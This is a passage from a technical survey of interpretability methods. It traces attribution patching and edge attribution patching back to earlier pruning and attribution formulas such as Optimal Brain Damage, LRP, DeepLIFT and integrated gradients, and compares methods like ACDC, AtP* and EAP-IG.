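They also suggested putting a gate on each connection. The derivative with respect to such a gate is the value passing along the connection times the gradient at the receiving end. Edge attribution patching has the same form when the counterfactual is zero. They didn't test the idea, but they reported that Yann Le Cun had independently developed a similar procedure for connections.

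A year later, Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, published a criterion for deleting individual weights. They dropped the first-order term, because training ends roughly where the gradient of the average error with respect to each weight is zero. That left the second-order term,

$$s_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\,h_{kk}\,u_k^2,$$

where $u_k$ is the weight and $h_{kk}$ is the second derivative of the error with respect to it. In a network of about 2,600 weights that read handwritten digits, the summed scores predicted the rise in error well for the first 800 or so deletions. After that the error rose faster than predicted, partly because the formula ignores interactions between weights.

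The first-order term is only useless on average. On a single example it can be large, and Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, took its absolute value before averaging over examples. Their criterion for a hidden activation $h$ and a loss $C$ is

$$|C(h=0) - C(h)| \approx \left|\frac{\partial C}{\partial h}\,h\right|.$$

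They applied it to feature maps, the grids of activations that an image network's filters produce, averaging the products over each grid first. To check the estimates, they trained VGG-16, an image network with 4,224 feature maps, further to recognize 200 bird species, then removed the maps one at a time and measured the change in loss. Removing a map this way is activation patching with zeros in place of counterfactual activations.

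Within a layer, the estimated and measured rankings had an average correlation of 0.73. The correlation was highest in the first layer, at 0.95, and lowest in the eighth, at 0.54. When Molchanov and colleagues ranked all the maps in one list, it fell to 0.14, because the raw scores differed in scale from layer to layer. Rescaling each layer's scores brought it back to 0.73. Circuit researchers also rank heads from different layers by gradient scores, so they could run into the same problem.

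Apart from the absolute value, Molchanov and colleagues' criterion is the same as Mozer and Smolensky's. They don't cite Mozer and Smolensky, but they note that Mikhail Figurnov and colleagues had independently arrived at a similar score in 2016. So the first-order estimate of a deletion's effect had appeared at least three times in pruning research before Nanda derived it for patching.

### Attention heads

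Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, applied the same idea to transformers. They put a gate on each attention head and derived the score

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|,$$

where $\mathrm{Att}_h(x)$ is the head's output on example $x$ and $L$ is the loss. They pointed out that it is equivalent to Molchanov's criterion. Removing heads in order of this score, they could delete 40% of the heads of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and 20% of the heads of a translation model, without a noticeable loss of performance. Ordering the heads by the measured effect of removing each one alone took longer and worked less well. An estimate can beat the measurement here because the effect of removing one head is itself a poor guide to the effect of removing fifty.

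A circuit researcher who ablates heads to zero would use the same formula, but for a different purpose. Averaging the loss over a whole dataset finds heads that the model needs in general, which may not be the heads that pick out "Mary" in a sentence about a bag. Using sentences of one type and replacing the loss with a logit difference would have been a small change to the code, but compressing a model didn't require it.

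Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, came closer to that purpose. They used LRP to pass the logit of a translation model's preferred word back to the heads that read the source sentence. Attention multiplies activations, which LRP's basic rule doesn't cover, so they used propagation rules that Yanzhuo Ding and colleagues had written for translation models in 2017. These rules divide a product's relevance among its factors in proportion to their values, and don't account for nonlinear functions.

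In each layer, a few heads received much more relevance than the rest. Voita and colleagues then looked at what those heads attended to. Some pointed to the neighbouring word, and some linked a verb to its subject or object. One head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences that contained an uncommon one.

Voita and colleagues checked the ranking with a different method. They added a trainable gate to each head, penalized open gates, and continued training. The heads with recognizable functions closed last. On English-to-Russian translation, removing 38 of the 48 heads lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 0.15 points from about 30. Scoring heads, describing their functions and then removing the others is most of what circuit researchers do, but Voita and colleagues didn't trace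 connections between heads. The extra training also makes the result harder to interpret, because as the number of heads fell, some of the remaining ones took on functions that other heads had performed.

In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) pruned image networks by LRP score. They used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ and summed the relevance over each filter. They started each backward pass from 1 instead of the class score, so that every example counted equally. After they removed 55% of ResNet-50's filters, retraining after each step, the network classified types of scene with 85.4% accuracy, compared with 80.3% when pruned by Molchanov's criterion and 88.3% without pruning.

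The gap was much larger without retraining. When Yeom and colleagues pruned networks to recognize three classes, using ten images of each to compute the scores, LRP beat Molchanov's criterion by up to 9.6 percentage points on VGG-16 and up to 61.8 on ResNet-18. They attributed this to stability. A gradient jumps when a ReLU switches on or off, so a slightly different sample of images can change which units are kept. In toy networks, the 250 neurons rated most important on different random samples overlapped by about 93% for LRP and 48% for activation times gradient.

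That is strong evidence that LRP's rules can do something the gradient can't, even though Sixt and Landgraf found that this particular rule's heat maps depend very little on the class. The two findings are compatible because pruning requires a stable list of units that carry useful signal, while circuit research requires knowing which units favour one answer over another. High accuracy after pruning also doesn't show that a score predicts the effect of removing any single unit. Still, pruning needs little change to be used for finding circuits. In *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*, Vakilzadeh Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) computed LRP scores on examples of one task and called what remained after pruning a circuit.

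### Explaining what hidden units contribute

In 2018, three American groups asked which hidden units were responsible for a prediction. Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, split a network at a chosen layer into a lower part $h$ and an upper part $g$. They defined the influence of unit $j$ as an average gradient:

$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\Big|_{z=h(x)}\right].$$

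The researcher chooses the distribution $P$, which can be a single image or all images of a class, and the output to explain, which can be the difference between two classes. For "sports car" minus "convertible", the most influential unit in one layer responded to the car's roof. This contrast closely resembles the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".

Leino and colleagues also tested their units as a group by keeping the most influential units in one layer, setting the others to zero and measuring how well the network recognized a single class. As few as 1% of the layer's 4,096 units were enough to match the original network on that class. Larger selections, still under a quarter of the layer, did better than the original. The share of chainsaw images recognized, for example, rose from 14% to 71%. When units were selected by activation alone, the network matched the original only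 if at least half of the layer's units remained. Circuit researchers also measure faithfulness by ablating everything outside a chosen set, but a set of units in a single layer has no connections, so it can't show how the network builds one feature from another.

An average gradient ignores how active a unit is, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, showed that it can even have the wrong sign. They proposed conductance, which measures how much of an integrated-gradients score flows through a hidden unit $y$. At each point on the straight path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, conductance splits the gradient with the chain rule and keeps the part that passes through $y$:

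$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha,$$

with both derivatives taken at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$. Suppose that $y = 2x$ and the output is the smaller of $y$ and 1. At $x = 1$ the output has levelled off, so activation times gradient gives the hidden unit a score of 0. Conductance, with a baseline of zero, gives it the whole output, 1.

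Activation times gradient predicted the effects of ablation better than conductance did. Dhamdhere and colleagues took 100 photographs, removed ten important filters for each, one at a time, and compared the change in the class score with four measures. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for Leino's influence and 0.07 for activation alone. They considered the test biased, since removing one filter at a time is much like computing a gradient. That may be a fair objection if the goal is to explain a prediction. But patching also changes one component at a time, so the test is well suited to choosing a score that approximates patching. For that purpose, the result was a reason in 2018 to use activation times gradient, which is also simpler than conductance.

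Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then simplified conductance. The sum over inputs in its formula is just the chain rule for how fast $y$ changes as the input moves, so

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha.$$

This is integrated gradients applied to the hidden layer itself. The activations follow whatever route the moving input sends them along, which is usually not a straight line. A computer approximates the integral by taking steps, multiplying the gradient by the change in activation at each step and adding up the products. With one step, the result is

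$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,(y - y^0),$$

where $y^0$ is the unit's activation on the baseline input.

Shrikumar and colleagues included this one-step score in their comparison. They used a network that classifies handwritten digits, with a black image as the reference. In a given layer, they took the 10% of neurons whose activations differed most from the reference run and set them to their reference values. They then measured how far each method's summed scores were from the resulting change in output. In the second layer, the mean error was 255.3 for the one-step score and 255.5 for ten steps of integration, so the extra steps did not reduce the error. DeepLIFT in its default form, which uses the RevealCancel rule in some layers, had an error of 145.7. The one-step score took 14 seconds to compute, and the ten-step version took 564. Shrikumar and colleagues still advised against the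 one-step score in most cases because of saturation.

Replacing the black image with a counterfactual prompt turns the one-step score into attribution patching, up to a sign, and the intervention into activation patching. This is probably the closest precedent for either method in the attribution literature. However, a black image removes everything about the digit, whereas a matched prompt changes a single detail. Shrikumar and colleagues wanted a good explanation and used the intervention to test it, while Nanda wanted the result of the intervention and used the gradient to estimate it with less compute.

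Chris Olah also scored hidden units this way before he named mechanistic interpretability. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), he and his colleagues built interactive displays that label each hidden channel with an image of what activates it. They estimated each channel's effect on a class by multiplying its activation by the gradient, and they also proposed attributing from one hidden layer to another. At least one founder of the field therefore knew the formula, but he used it to help people understand networks rather than to predict the effect of an ablation.

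Reduan Achtibat, Wojciech Samek, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues published concept relevance propagation in 2023. It runs LRP backward from a class, but at a chosen layer it sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the ones of interest. In the small network from the previous section, where $y = 2h_1 + h_2$ and the input is (2, 1), keeping only $h_1$ leaves a score of 4 for $x_1$ and −2 for $x_2$. For a photograph, the result is a heat map of what one channel contributed to the prediction. Repeating the filtering at successive layers shows which lower channels contribute to a higher one, and Achtibat and colleagues drew the results as graphs. These have nodes and edges like a circuit, but the method filters only the backward pass and leaves the forward computation unchanged, so it doesn't test whether the edges matter.

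### Paths and interactions

The basic LRP rule gave $x_1$ a score of 6 in the small network by adding 4 that arrived through $h_1$ to 2 that arrived through $h_2$. Keeping the two amounts separate gives a score for each path:

$$R_{i\to j\to y} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\cdot\frac{a_j w_{jy}}{z_y}\cdot y.$$

Thomas Schnake, Klaus-Robert Müller, Grégoire Montavon and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 for graph neural networks. These networks process data such as molecules, and each layer updates every atom using its neighbours. A walk is a sequence of atoms, one for each layer. If the rule conserves relevance, the relevances of all the walks add up to the output. Walks can show when an atom matters only in combination with a particular neighbour, which a heat map can't.

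A path's relevance isn't always the effect of cutting it. In the small network, one can cut a path by removing an input's contribution to one hidden unit and leaving its contribution to the other in place:

| Path | Relevance | Fall in output when cut |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 \to h_1 \to y$ | 4 | 2 |
| $x_1 \to h_2 \to y$ | 2 | 2 |
| $x_2 \to h_1 \to y$ | −2 | −2 |
| $x_2 \to h_2 \to y$ | 1 | 1 |

The score is wrong for the path whose removal switches $h_1$ off. Scoring paths instead of inputs gives a more detailed explanation, but it is still linear and fails in the same cases as scoring inputs.

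Yaru Hao and colleagues, in China, scored interactions between words. Their 2021 method, attention attribution, applies integrated gradients to a head's attention pattern $A_h$:

$$\mathrm{Attr}_h(A) = A_h \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\alpha A)}{\partial A_h}\,d\alpha,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each entry scores the connection from one word to another within one head, against a baseline of no attention at all. According to *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023), Hao and colleagues kept only BERT's important heads and built an attribution tree to show how information combines inside the model. Such a tree has edges between word positions, and so it resembles a circuit more than a list of heads does. It doesn't separate the effects of one head on another, and the baseline is artificial, since a softmax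 always produces weights that sum to one.

Paths through particular heads are the subject of *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020), by Kaiji Lu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, where Leino had worked on internal influence. By the chain rule, the gradient of an output with respect to an input is a sum over all the paths between them, and each path contributes the product of the derivatives along it. For a path $\pi$ through the nodes $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, the influence is

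$$I(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\left[\prod_{i=1}^{k-1}\frac{\partial \pi_{i+1}}{\partial \pi_i}(z)\right],$$

where $D$ is usually the straight line from a baseline to the input, as in integrated gradients. The output can be a contrast, such as BERT's preference for "is" over "are" in a gap.

BERT has far too many paths to score them all. In each of its 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or bypass them, then go through the MLP or bypass it. That makes 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths in total, or about $10^{17}$, before counting the choice of word positions. Lu and colleagues therefore searched greedily, starting from a coarse pattern representing many paths and repeatedly adding the node that carried the most influence. They found that a significant portion of the influence bypassed the attention heads through the residual stream. The patterns accounted for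 far more of BERT's performance than explanations based on attention weights or on whole layers.

Lu and colleagues used gradients to select the heads and connections behind one grammatical choice, then tested them against the model's performance. The result is close to what researchers after 2022 call a circuit. But they measured influence against a baseline without content, not against a matched sentence with a plural subject. Their patterns therefore include the heads that detect whether the subject is singular, along with everything else that helps BERT choose "is", such as recognizing that the gap needs a verb.

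## Is attribution patching gradient times input under another name?

Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022 to reduce the compute that activation patching requires. He presented it as a linear approximation to that experiment, not as a way of explaining predictions. The derivation is short enough to compare with the older formulas term by term.

### The derivation

Let $a$ be an activation's value in the original run and $a'$ its value in the counterfactual run. Nanda patches in the restoring direction. He puts the original value into the counterfactual run and measures how far the output moves toward the original answer. To estimate that movement, he treats the output measure $m$ as a function of this one activation and expands it to first order around the counterfactual value:

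$$\text{effect of restoring} \approx (a - a')\cdot\nabla m\,\big|_{\text{counterfactual run}}.$$

The computation has four steps:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save every activation.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save every activation.
3. Do one backward pass on the counterfactual run, starting from $m$, and save the gradient at every activation.
4. For each component, subtract the two saved values, multiply by the gradient entry by entry, and add up the products.

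Only step 4 has to be repeated for each component, and it doesn't involve running the model. This is why Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold saving for GPT-2 XL. He concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair to activation patching, because a careful researcher would first patch each head at all positions together, then patch individual positions only for the heads that mattered.

To estimate the effect of overwriting an original value instead, exchange the two runs:

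$$\text{effect of overwriting} \approx (a' - a)\cdot\nabla m\,\big|_{\text{original run}}.$$

The small ReLU network from the earlier sections, with $y = 2h_1 + h_2$, shows how this works. The original input is (2, 1), which gives an output of 5. Take (0, 1) as the counterfactual input, which gives an output of 1. Overwriting one value at a time has these effects:

| Value overwritten | Original | Counterfactual | Gradient | Estimate | True effect |
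|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 | −2 |
| $h_2$ | 3 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 |
| $x_1$ | 2 | 0 | 3 | −6 | −4 |
| $x_2$ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates for the hidden units are exact because the output is a linear function of them. The estimate for $x_1$ is too large by 2, the same error that gradient times input made, because $h_1$ switches off partway through the change in $x_1$.

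In the restoring direction, the error at $x_1$ has the opposite sign. The unit $h_1$ is off in the counterfactual run, so the gradient there includes only the route through $h_2$. The estimate is 2, but the true effect is 4. For the same pair of inputs, the estimate can therefore overstate or understate a component's importance, depending on which run supplies the gradient.

### What the counterfactual changes

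Setting $a' = 0$ in the overwriting formula gives $-a\cdot\nabla m(a)$, which is activation times gradient with the opposite sign. The sign differs because gradient times input measures what a value contributes, while patching measures the effect of removing it.

Nanda describes this special case as a variant called attention attribution, which drops the counterfactual prompt and multiplies each attention weight by its gradient on a single prompt. He explains it as a linear approximation to setting the weight to zero. (Yaru Hao and colleagues published a different method under the same name in 2021, which averages the gradient along a path.) Nanda's version works on any text because it needs no matching prompt, and on the sentence about John and Mary it picked out many of the important heads. But Nanda thought it also picked up connections that help the model work out that the next word should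 be a name, rather than which name.

The substitution also works in reverse. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, started from the pruning score of Michel and colleagues and changed its gate $\xi$ so that it moves a head's output from its original value to its counterfactual value:

$$\frac{\partial m}{\partial \xi}\Big|_{\xi=1} = (a - a')\cdot\nabla m(a), \qquad \text{where the head outputs } \xi a + (1-\xi)a'.$$

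They noted that one change to the gate turns a pruning score from 2019 into attribution patching, up to an absolute value.

That change affects which components get a nonzero score. In the small network, gradient times input gave $x_2$ a score of −1, but attribution patching gives it 0 because $x_2$ is the same in both runs. In the pair of sentences about John and Mary, only the name before "gave" differs. A language model processes text from left to right, so every activation before that name is identical in the two runs and gets a score of exactly zero, whatever its gradient. With a zero baseline, many of those activations would get a nonzero score, including those of heads that recognize English or detect that a name should come next.

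### DeepLIFT had the same two runs

DeepLIFT's reference run corresponds to the counterfactual run in attribution patching. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues pointed out that gradient times input implicitly uses a reference of zeros, and described it as a case of "gradient×Δinput", where Δ is the difference from the reference. This is attribution patching's formula applied to inputs. The reference can be a matched sentence as well as a neutral input such as a black image.

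DeepLIFT itself uses average slopes instead of gradients. With (0, 1) as the reference, the multiplier for $x_1$ is again 2, so its contribution is 2 × 2 = 4, which matches the true effect. Swapping the two runs changes only the sign.

The match is guaranteed in this example because DeepLIFT's contributions must add up to the difference in output, and $x_1$ is the only input that differs, so it has to receive all 4. The match may not hold for a hidden unit in a deeper network, because patching one unit leaves its neighbours at their original values, while DeepLIFT takes its slopes from two runs in which the neighbours changed too.

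### Where Nanda found the estimate poor

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. The two agreed well for the outputs of individual heads, for the queries, keys, values and attention patterns inside them, and for the outputs of whole layers except the first MLP layer. They agreed poorly for that layer and for the residual stream.

His general explanation is the size of the change. One head's output is a small part of the residual stream, so replacing it keeps the model close to the point where the gradient is correct, while replacing the whole residual stream at a position moves the model much further. In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer seems to work as an extension of the token embedding, the vector that stands for each word. Words are discrete, so there is little reason to expect the points on a straight line between two words' vectors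 to be meaningful.

Nanda had still expected good estimates for the residual stream near the last layer, where little computation remains before the logits. Layer normalization turned out to be the obstacle. Leaving out the mean and the learned scale, the logit difference is $w\cdot n/|n|$ for a final residual vector $n$ and a fixed vector $w$. Making $n$ longer has no effect after the division, so the gradient has no component along $n$. Suppose the two runs have final vectors of equal length at an angle $\theta$, with logit differences of 3 and −3. Overwriting the original vector changes the logit difference by −6, but the estimate is

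$$-3 - 3\cos\theta,$$

which is −4.5 at 60 degrees and only −3 at 90 degrees.

Nanda suggested using a stop-gradient to treat the length $|n|$ as a constant in the backward pass. In this example, that gives exactly −6. The method fails when only the length changes. If the counterfactual vector has the same direction and is twice as long, the true effect is 0 and the stop-gradient estimate is 3. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) analyzed the geometry in *AtP* and found that holding the length constant gives the smaller error at angles above 60 degrees, except in some cases where the counterfactual vector is much longer than the original. For small changes, it often gives the larger error. Their analysis covers only normalization, not a whole language model, but it implies that researchers should use the stop-gradient for residual streams and not for single heads and neurons.

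Nanda also noticed an error that can help people find the parts of a circuit. When a patch disables one of the heads that copy the name, backup heads take over, and the real effect of the patch can be close to zero. The linear estimate doesn't fully capture this compensation, so it may still mark the disabled head as important.

He recommended using attribution patching to find candidates, then checking them with activation patching. Ruling out a component that wrongly scores high takes one extra forward pass, but components that wrongly score near zero go unchecked.

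### Scoring connections

A list of important heads doesn't show which heads feed into which. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for these connections, or edges, with Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which uses real patches. ACDC starts with all the edges and works backward from the output. At each edge, it replaces the value the edge carries with its counterfactual value and runs the model. If this moves the predictions away from the full model's by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The distance is usually the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

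In one test task, "greater-than", GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges, all of which researchers had already found by hand. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC systematically misses heads that work against the correct answer, so *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) overstates the result when it credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for greater-than and indirect object identification.

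ACDC needs about one forward pass per edge and prompt. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the patches with gradient estimates and called the result edge attribution patching (EAP). It needs no more passes than attribution patching because of the way the residual stream works. The input $r_v$ of a component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. A change in one term of a sum has the same effect as an equal change in the sum, so every edge into $v$ has the same gradient, and the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

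$$(a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial r_v}.$$

One backward pass computes the gradient for every $v$. Nanda had already given this formula, and Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their argument is essentially his. They added a search procedure that averages the scores over many prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute value and keeps the top $k$.

In the small network, where the counterfactual happens to set $x_1$ to zero, the edges from $x_1$ to $h_1$ and $h_2$ score −4 and −2. Apart from the sign, these scores match the path relevances from the basic LRP rule, including the error on the path through $h_1$. Mozer and Smolensky's idea of a gate on every connection has also returned. The software described in *how to do patching fast* puts an adjustable mask on each edge and uses the gradient with respect to that mask as the edge's score.

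### How EAP compared with ACDC

Syed and colleagues compared the methods on indirect object identification, greater-than, and a "docstring" task in which a small attention-only model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. For each task, they treated a circuit that researchers had found by hand as correct. Plotting the share of correct edges a method keeps against the share of wrong edges it keeps, as it keeps more edges overall, gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 for a perfect ranking of the edges and 0.5 for a random one.

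EAP had the largest area on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the largest on the third. EAP's result is good for a method that takes three passes per prompt pair, but the hand-found circuits are an uncertain standard. Conmy and colleagues warn that these circuits probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

ACDC was also an erratic competitor. The areas that Conmy and colleagues had reported earlier depend heavily on the output measure. Their task measures were the logit difference for two of the tasks and a difference in probabilities for greater-than. The last column is for their version of the pruning score, the one equivalent to attribution patching:

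| Task | ACDC, KL divergence | ACDC, task measure | Pruning score, task measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.868 | 0.589 | 0.227 |
| Greater-than | 0.883 | 0.461 | 0.275 |
| Docstring | 0.434 | 0.972 | 0.177 |

In the last column, details of the ranking mattered more than the formula. Conmy and colleagues got results far worse than random with the same first-order formula that gave Syed and colleagues the best results overall. Conmy and colleagues scored components and then counted every edge between the ones they kept, but that can't be the main reason for their poor results, because the areas were still only 0.17 to 0.37 when they judged the method on components alone. They also rescaled the scores layer by layer, which may have hidden real differences between layers, although similar rescaling had helped Molchanov and colleagues.

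EAP can't use the KL divergence as its metric. The divergence between the original run and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient there is also zero and every edge would score zero. Mozer and Smolensky had a milder form of this problem with the squared error.

Syed and colleagues then checked whether EAP did well because its estimates were accurate, and found that on the docstring task they were not. The estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the real effects ($R^2 = 0.27$), and the slope of the best-fitting line, 0.531, suggests that they were about twice as large as the real effects. The worst errors they examined were on edges from the embeddings. As they moved the value on these edges from original to counterfactual, the output changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the starting slope overestimated the effect. Running EAP first and then ACDC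 on the remaining edges gave better results than EAP alone.

### AtP* and the components that go missing

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, focused on components that matter but receive attribution patching scores near zero. They found two common causes, modified the method to address them, and called the result AtP*.

One cause is saturated attention. If only one key changes, the attention weight on its position is a sigmoid function of the match between query and key. Suppose the sigmoid's input is 8 in the original run and −2 in the counterfactual run. The weight falls by 0.88, from 0.9997 to 0.12, but the slope at 8 is only 0.0003, so the linear estimate of the fall is 0.003. Attribution patching can therefore estimate almost no effect for a head that switches its attention completely from one word to another.

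The repair is to compute the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from there on:

$$\big(A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{original}}\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial A}.$$

Doing this for all the queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. For a single key, it is equivalent to replacing the sigmoid's slope at one end with its average slope between the two values, as DeepLIFT's Rescale rule does. However, Kramár and colleagues change one query or key at a time and keep the rest at their original values, as a patch does, whereas DeepLIFT would use a reference run in which all of them had changed.

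The other cause is cancellation. A neuron can raise the logit difference directly through the residual stream and lower it indirectly through later layers. If the direct effect is 2 and the indirect effect is −1.8, the total is 0.2. If the estimate overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the indirect effect becomes −1.98 and the total becomes 0.02, a tenth of the true value.

To break up such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. When a pass blocks the layer responsible for the indirect effect, the direct effect shows up in the score. This explanation only partly fits the three most serious misses that GradDrop corrected in one experiment. Two of the missed neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times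 as large as their total effects, but the third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

They tested the methods on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One prompt pair was about which country Barcelona or Beijing is in, another was a version of the John and Mary sentence, and a third consisted of two unrelated pieces of text. They also used sets of 100 and 120 prompt pairs. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest real effects, including those used to check candidates. They compared the methods with alternatives that included patching components one at a time in random order, and patching groups of components and then looking inside the groups with large effects.

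Plain attribution patching beat all the alternatives, and it was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated texts, where the changes between runs are neither small nor targeted. The attention repair made a large difference for queries and keys. GradDrop recovered some neurons on single prompt pairs, but its extra backward passes helped little on sets of prompts, because a cancellation on one pair rarely recurs on the next. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend the full AtP* for single pairs, the attention repair alone for attention components on many pairs, and the plain method for neurons on many pairs.

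These results only cover how well the estimates ranked components. Kramár and colleagues didn't report how close the estimates were to the sizes of the real effects, so their success is compatible with the poor fit that Syed and colleagues found. Their tests also mostly measured the effect of overwriting original values. When they restored original values instead, AtP* did notably worse on indirect object identification, and they had no satisfactory explanation. Even AtP* can miss components, so they added a check that patches random groups of the low-scoring ones and puts a statistical upper limit on the largest undetected effect among them.

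### The same formula with a different target

Attribution patching shares its formula with gradient times input. The only difference is that attribution patching uses a counterfactual value where gradient times input, applied to activations, uses zero. Shrikumar and colleagues had already written down the general form. EAP also shares the formula, because it applies the same product to the terms of a sum. The two fixes in AtP* go beyond gradient times input, although the one for attention is close to DeepLIFT.

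Attribution patching and gradient times input have different targets. Attribution research usually used gradient times input to divide an output among the inputs, so the shares were supposed to add up. The effects of patches need not add up, since patching either of two redundant heads alone can have no effect. Researchers can also check an attribution patching score by running the patch, which is how Syed and colleagues discovered that their scores were about twice as large as they should have been.

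Pruning researchers already had a target of this kind, and only the replacement value is new compared with their scores. But that value strongly influences which edges a search finds. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC with zeros instead of counterfactual activations, still using the KL divergence, its area under the ROC curve fell from 0.868 to 0.226 on indirect object identification and from 0.883 to 0.276 on greater-than. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit is certain, zeros raised the areas from 0.600 and 0.200 to a perfect 1.

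## What do integrated-gradients steps and second-order terms add to circuit discovery?

Attribution patching becomes inaccurate when the gradient changes between the original and the counterfactual value. Researchers can reduce the error by taking the gradient at more points or by using second derivatives to predict how the gradient will change. Circuit researchers borrowed the first method from attribution research in 2024 and tried the second in 2026.

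### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. Their example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 2 but is flat at $x = 2$, where gradient times input gives a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

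$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the slope is 1 for half the distance and 0 for the rest. The average slope is ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

The same average corrects the error in the small ReLU network. When $x_1$ goes from 2 to 0, the output falls by 4, but attribution patching estimates a fall of 6. The gradient is 3 until $x_1$ reaches 1, where $h_1$ switches off and the gradient drops to 1. The average gradient is 2, so the estimate becomes 2 × (−2) = −4, which matches the true effect.

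This match follows from a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness: the scores of all the inputs add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. At each point on the line, the rate at which $F$ changes is the sum of each input's gradient times that input's rate of change, so integrating this sum along the line gives the total change. As with DeepLIFT, if only one input changes, its score must equal the true effect, but if several change, only the sum of their scores must equal the true effect. For example, if $F$ returns the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), integrated gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, even though patching either number to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

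A curved path between the same two points also satisfies completeness, but can divide the total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two inputs with the same role and the same values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that such uniqueness proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance. Circuit researchers have to choose a path in practice, because they can move the prompt, one component or all the components at once.

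### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, brought the method into circuit discovery. They called EAP "essentially identical" to gradient times input with a baseline, and reasoned that the known repair for one should work for the other. Their method, EAP-IG, has four steps:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every component's output.
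2. Blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in $m$ different proportions, and run the model on each blend.
3. Do a backward pass for each blend, and average the gradients at the input of each component.
4. For each edge, multiply the change in the sending component's output by the average gradient at the receiving component.

With $z$ and $z'$ for the original and counterfactual embeddings, the score of the edge from $u$ to $v$ is

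$$(a_u' - a_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial r_v},$$

where $L$ is the output measure with its sign reversed and $r_v$ is the input of $v$. With $m = 1$ this is EAP. In the small network, EAP scored the edge from $x_1$ to $h_1$ at −4, although cutting it changes the output by −2. With many steps, EAP-IG gives −2.

Completeness doesn't generally carry over to internal edges, because the path is straight only in the embeddings. Suppose $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, the output is $h^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 2. The activation $h$ stays at 0 for the first half of the path and then rises to 1. The gradient with respect to $h$ is $2h$, which averages ½ over the path of $x$, so the score has a size of ½, although the true effect is 1. The conductance formula that Shrikumar and colleagues derived in 2018 avoids this by multiplying each gradient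 by the change in $h$ at that step.

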